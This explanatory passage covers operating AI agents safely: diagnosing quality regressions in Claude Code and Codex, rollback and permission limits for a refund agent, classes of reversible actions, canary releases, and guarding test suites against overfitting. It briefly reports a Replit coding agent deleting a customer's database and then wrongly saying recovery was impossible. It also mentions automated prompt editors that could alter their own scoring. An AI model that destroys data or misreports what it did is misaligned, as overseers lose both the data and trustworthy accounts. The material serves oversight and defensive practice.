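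Stella Laurenzo, a user who audited 6,852 session files, found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A team could monitor that sequence of tool calls without evaluating the agent's answers.

The author inferred the checks in this table. Anthropic has since adopted versions of some of them, but nobody has shown that the checks would have caught the faults in time.

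| Fault | Check that could plausibly have caught it |
|---|---|
| Misrouting | The same scenarios on every type of server, with live failures broken down by server |
| Corrupted output | Code that flags unexpected alphabets in answers |
| Dropped tokens | A comparison of the fast calculation with an exact one under many server conditions |
| Lower reasoning effort | A live experiment on difficult tasks that counts how often users correct the agent |
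| Lost reasoning | A scenario with an hour's pause followed by several turns, run on the public build |
| Length limit | Removal of each new prompt line in turn, on a broad set of tests before release |

The lower reasoning effort differs from the other faults because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company accepted that loss for speed, but users disagreed with the tradeoff. More testing would have helped only if it had measured what users cared about.

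An investigation may also find no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its Codex agent. All staff moved to the public setup, and engineers removed over 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. They then tested each type of hardware and each recent version of the program. They found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug in under 0.25% of sessions that could switch the language mid-sentence. They also found that recent prompt changes were harmless.

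That investigation closed on October 31, 2025. According to johnzfitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a fault that had shipped on October 1 was still present afterward, and the developer did not report its cause and a way to reproduce it until January 8, 2026. A team that finds several small causes should keep watching the affected group, since there may be another.

### Choosing a response

The shop doesn't need to know the cause before it responds, and it can combine several responses.

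| Response | On the refund agent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return to Release 30 | Fast, and the shop knows how the old release behaved | Fails if the cause is outside the release, and brings back old faults |
| Repair | Keep the $100 rule in every summary | Removes the cause | Takes time and may introduce a new fault |
| Narrower permissions | Limit automatic refunds to $20, or remove `adjust_order_balance` | Limits the loss even if nobody knows the cause | More customers have to wait for staff |
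| Human review | Staff approve each refund before it goes out | Can stop a wrong payment before it happens | Slow, and tired reviewers approve mistakes |
| Stopping the agent | All requests go to staff | Prevents further actions by the agent | Honest customers wait, and the backlog grows |

A rollback is the obvious choice for the fault in Release 31 because the tests show that Release 30 works. If the supplier had changed the model without notice, there might be no old version to return to, and the shop would have to limit the agent's permissions while it looked for a repair or another model.

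Human review requires enough staff, who would spend about 17 hours a day on it if the shop received 10,000 requests a month and each took three minutes to review. Reviewing only refunds above $50 and long conversations might cut that to a few hours. But if the agent could show a customer someone else's address, a refund limit would not help, and the shop should stop the agent until engineers have closed off that access.

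The shop also has to check that the chosen response takes effect. After Anthropic announced it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user reported that such instructions were still in the system prompt, according to InfoQ. An engineer should read the version number in new traces, rerun the failed conversations, and then watch live requests from the affected group. If one in ten long conversations used to fail, 30 in a row without a failure would be fairly good evidence of a fix, since that would happen only 4% of the time if the fault were still there.

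### What a rollback cannot undo

Returning to Release 30 changes what the agent does next, but the $140 it has already sent stays in the customer's account. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. A team can restore the context from a copy, but it needs to take an action to reverse or offset each change in the world. Database researchers developed this idea in the 1980s for long transactions.

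Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes. The refund examples here are invented:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | The agent reads an order |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | The agent overwrites a private note that the harness has copied |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | The agent grants store credit, and the shop cancels it before anyone uses it |
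| R3 | Needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | The agent pays $140 to a customer, who has to agree to return it |
| R4 | Cannot be undone | The agent emails one customer's address to another |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone saved all of it, the agent or its operator already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A deleted file can meet these conditions if a backup exists. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database and said that recovery was impossible, but saved checkpoints made it possible. Without a saved copy of the data, reinstalling the old agent would not have recovered any of it.

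Restoring a backup can also erase good work done after the agent's change. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the whole file erased that person's edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

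Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 115 of the 203 that change something in R4. These labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with AI help, the new ratings matched the draft ratings for 75 tools and were higher for most of the rest.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* proposes a rule for automatic recovery. If the agent has only read data since it went wrong, the harness returns it to an earlier point in the conversation. If it has written any data since then, a person takes over. Going back is not enough if the cause is still there. For example, a misleading document in the policy store will mislead the agent again.

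For Release 31, the shop has to work through the affected conversations one by one. It can pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, ask for mistaken payments back or write them off, and inform anyone whose data the agent exposed. It should also remove memory notes that the faulty version wrote, such as "staff approve this customer's refunds by phone", because Release 30 would read them too. These repairs depend on what the harness recorded at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that reversing outside effects such as payments is the rarest form of rollback, and that it requires a link between each action and the stored information that led to it.

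### Limited releases and live experiments

A limited release leaves fewer actions to undo if the new version is faulty. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service with the new version the canary and the rest the control. If the canary handles 5% of traffic and 20% of its requests fail, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. The small share protects customers, but it also makes the fault hard to see in the overall rate, so the shop has to chart each version separately.

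The control should run at the same time as the canary. Google advises running one canary at a time and tracking no more than about a dozen measures, starting with those that most clearly affect users. Each customer should stay with one version, because the canary's reply can change what the customer writes next.

A small shop has to choose between limiting the risk and learning quickly. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a month and the new version raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%. With 5% of requests in the canary, the shop needs about 290 canary requests for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which takes more than two weeks. With 20% in the canary, it needs about 320, which takes five days. The shop could choose the larger share and reduce the risk by limiting the canary to refunds of up to $20, though this would leave larger refunds untested. It would have to compare the canary's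 results with those for refunds of up to $20 in the control.

A live experiment uses the same split, with customers assigned at random, to measure which version is better. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog has added such experiments to its product, so teams no longer have to rely only on fixed test sets. The refund shop could compare how often staff correct each version's decisions within the same number of days.

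Neither method helps if the shop measures the wrong thing. Anthropic already released changes to small canary groups before the faults of 2025, but the faults still reached users. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a proposal by Ponduru that moves a release through replay, a sandbox, a canary and an independent review before it reaches everyone, with criteria for rolling it back. The shop should write those criteria before the release starts, for example one payment above the limit or a failure rate 5 percentage points above the control's, because people are easily tempted to explain away a bad result during a release.

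### Turning the incident into a scenario

Engineers should turn one of the recorded long conversations with a wrong payment into a permanent test, which the agent passes only if it pays nothing and escalates. They then run the test on both releases. If the faulty release passes, the test is missing whatever caused the failure, such as the 40 earlier messages or the short summary.

Song recommends adding each such case permanently after the repair. A team may retire a case when the policy changes, but never because the agent keeps failing it. Song's example of release testing uses hypothetical numbers, so there is no measurement of how many repeat incidents this practice prevents.

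As the test suite grows, engineers who edit the prompt until every test passes may overfit the agent to those tests. For example, adding "never accept approval from Dana" would fix a scenario in which a customer names Dana, but the next customer might name Tom. A program that edits the prompt automatically can cause the same problem faster. Song adds that such a program must never be able to change its own scoring criteria.

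To guard against this, the shop can split its tests:

- An open set contains the incidents and some variations. Engineers can read these tests and use them every day.
- A protected set contains other variations, unrelated incidents and recent customer requests. Only a few people can read it, and the shop runs it just before a release.

If the agent passes 98% of the open tests but only 85% of equally hard protected ones, the engineers have probably fitted it to the open set. When someone reads a protected case to find out why the agent failed it, Song moves that case to the open set and replaces it with a new one.

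Test scores become less reliable when the shop uses them to make too many choices, even if nobody reads the tests. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 protected cases and keeps the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true success rate of 90% and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 95% on average, purely by luck. The shop should therefore choose between prompts on the open set, run only the finalist on the protected set, and regularly replace some of the protected cases with new customer requests.
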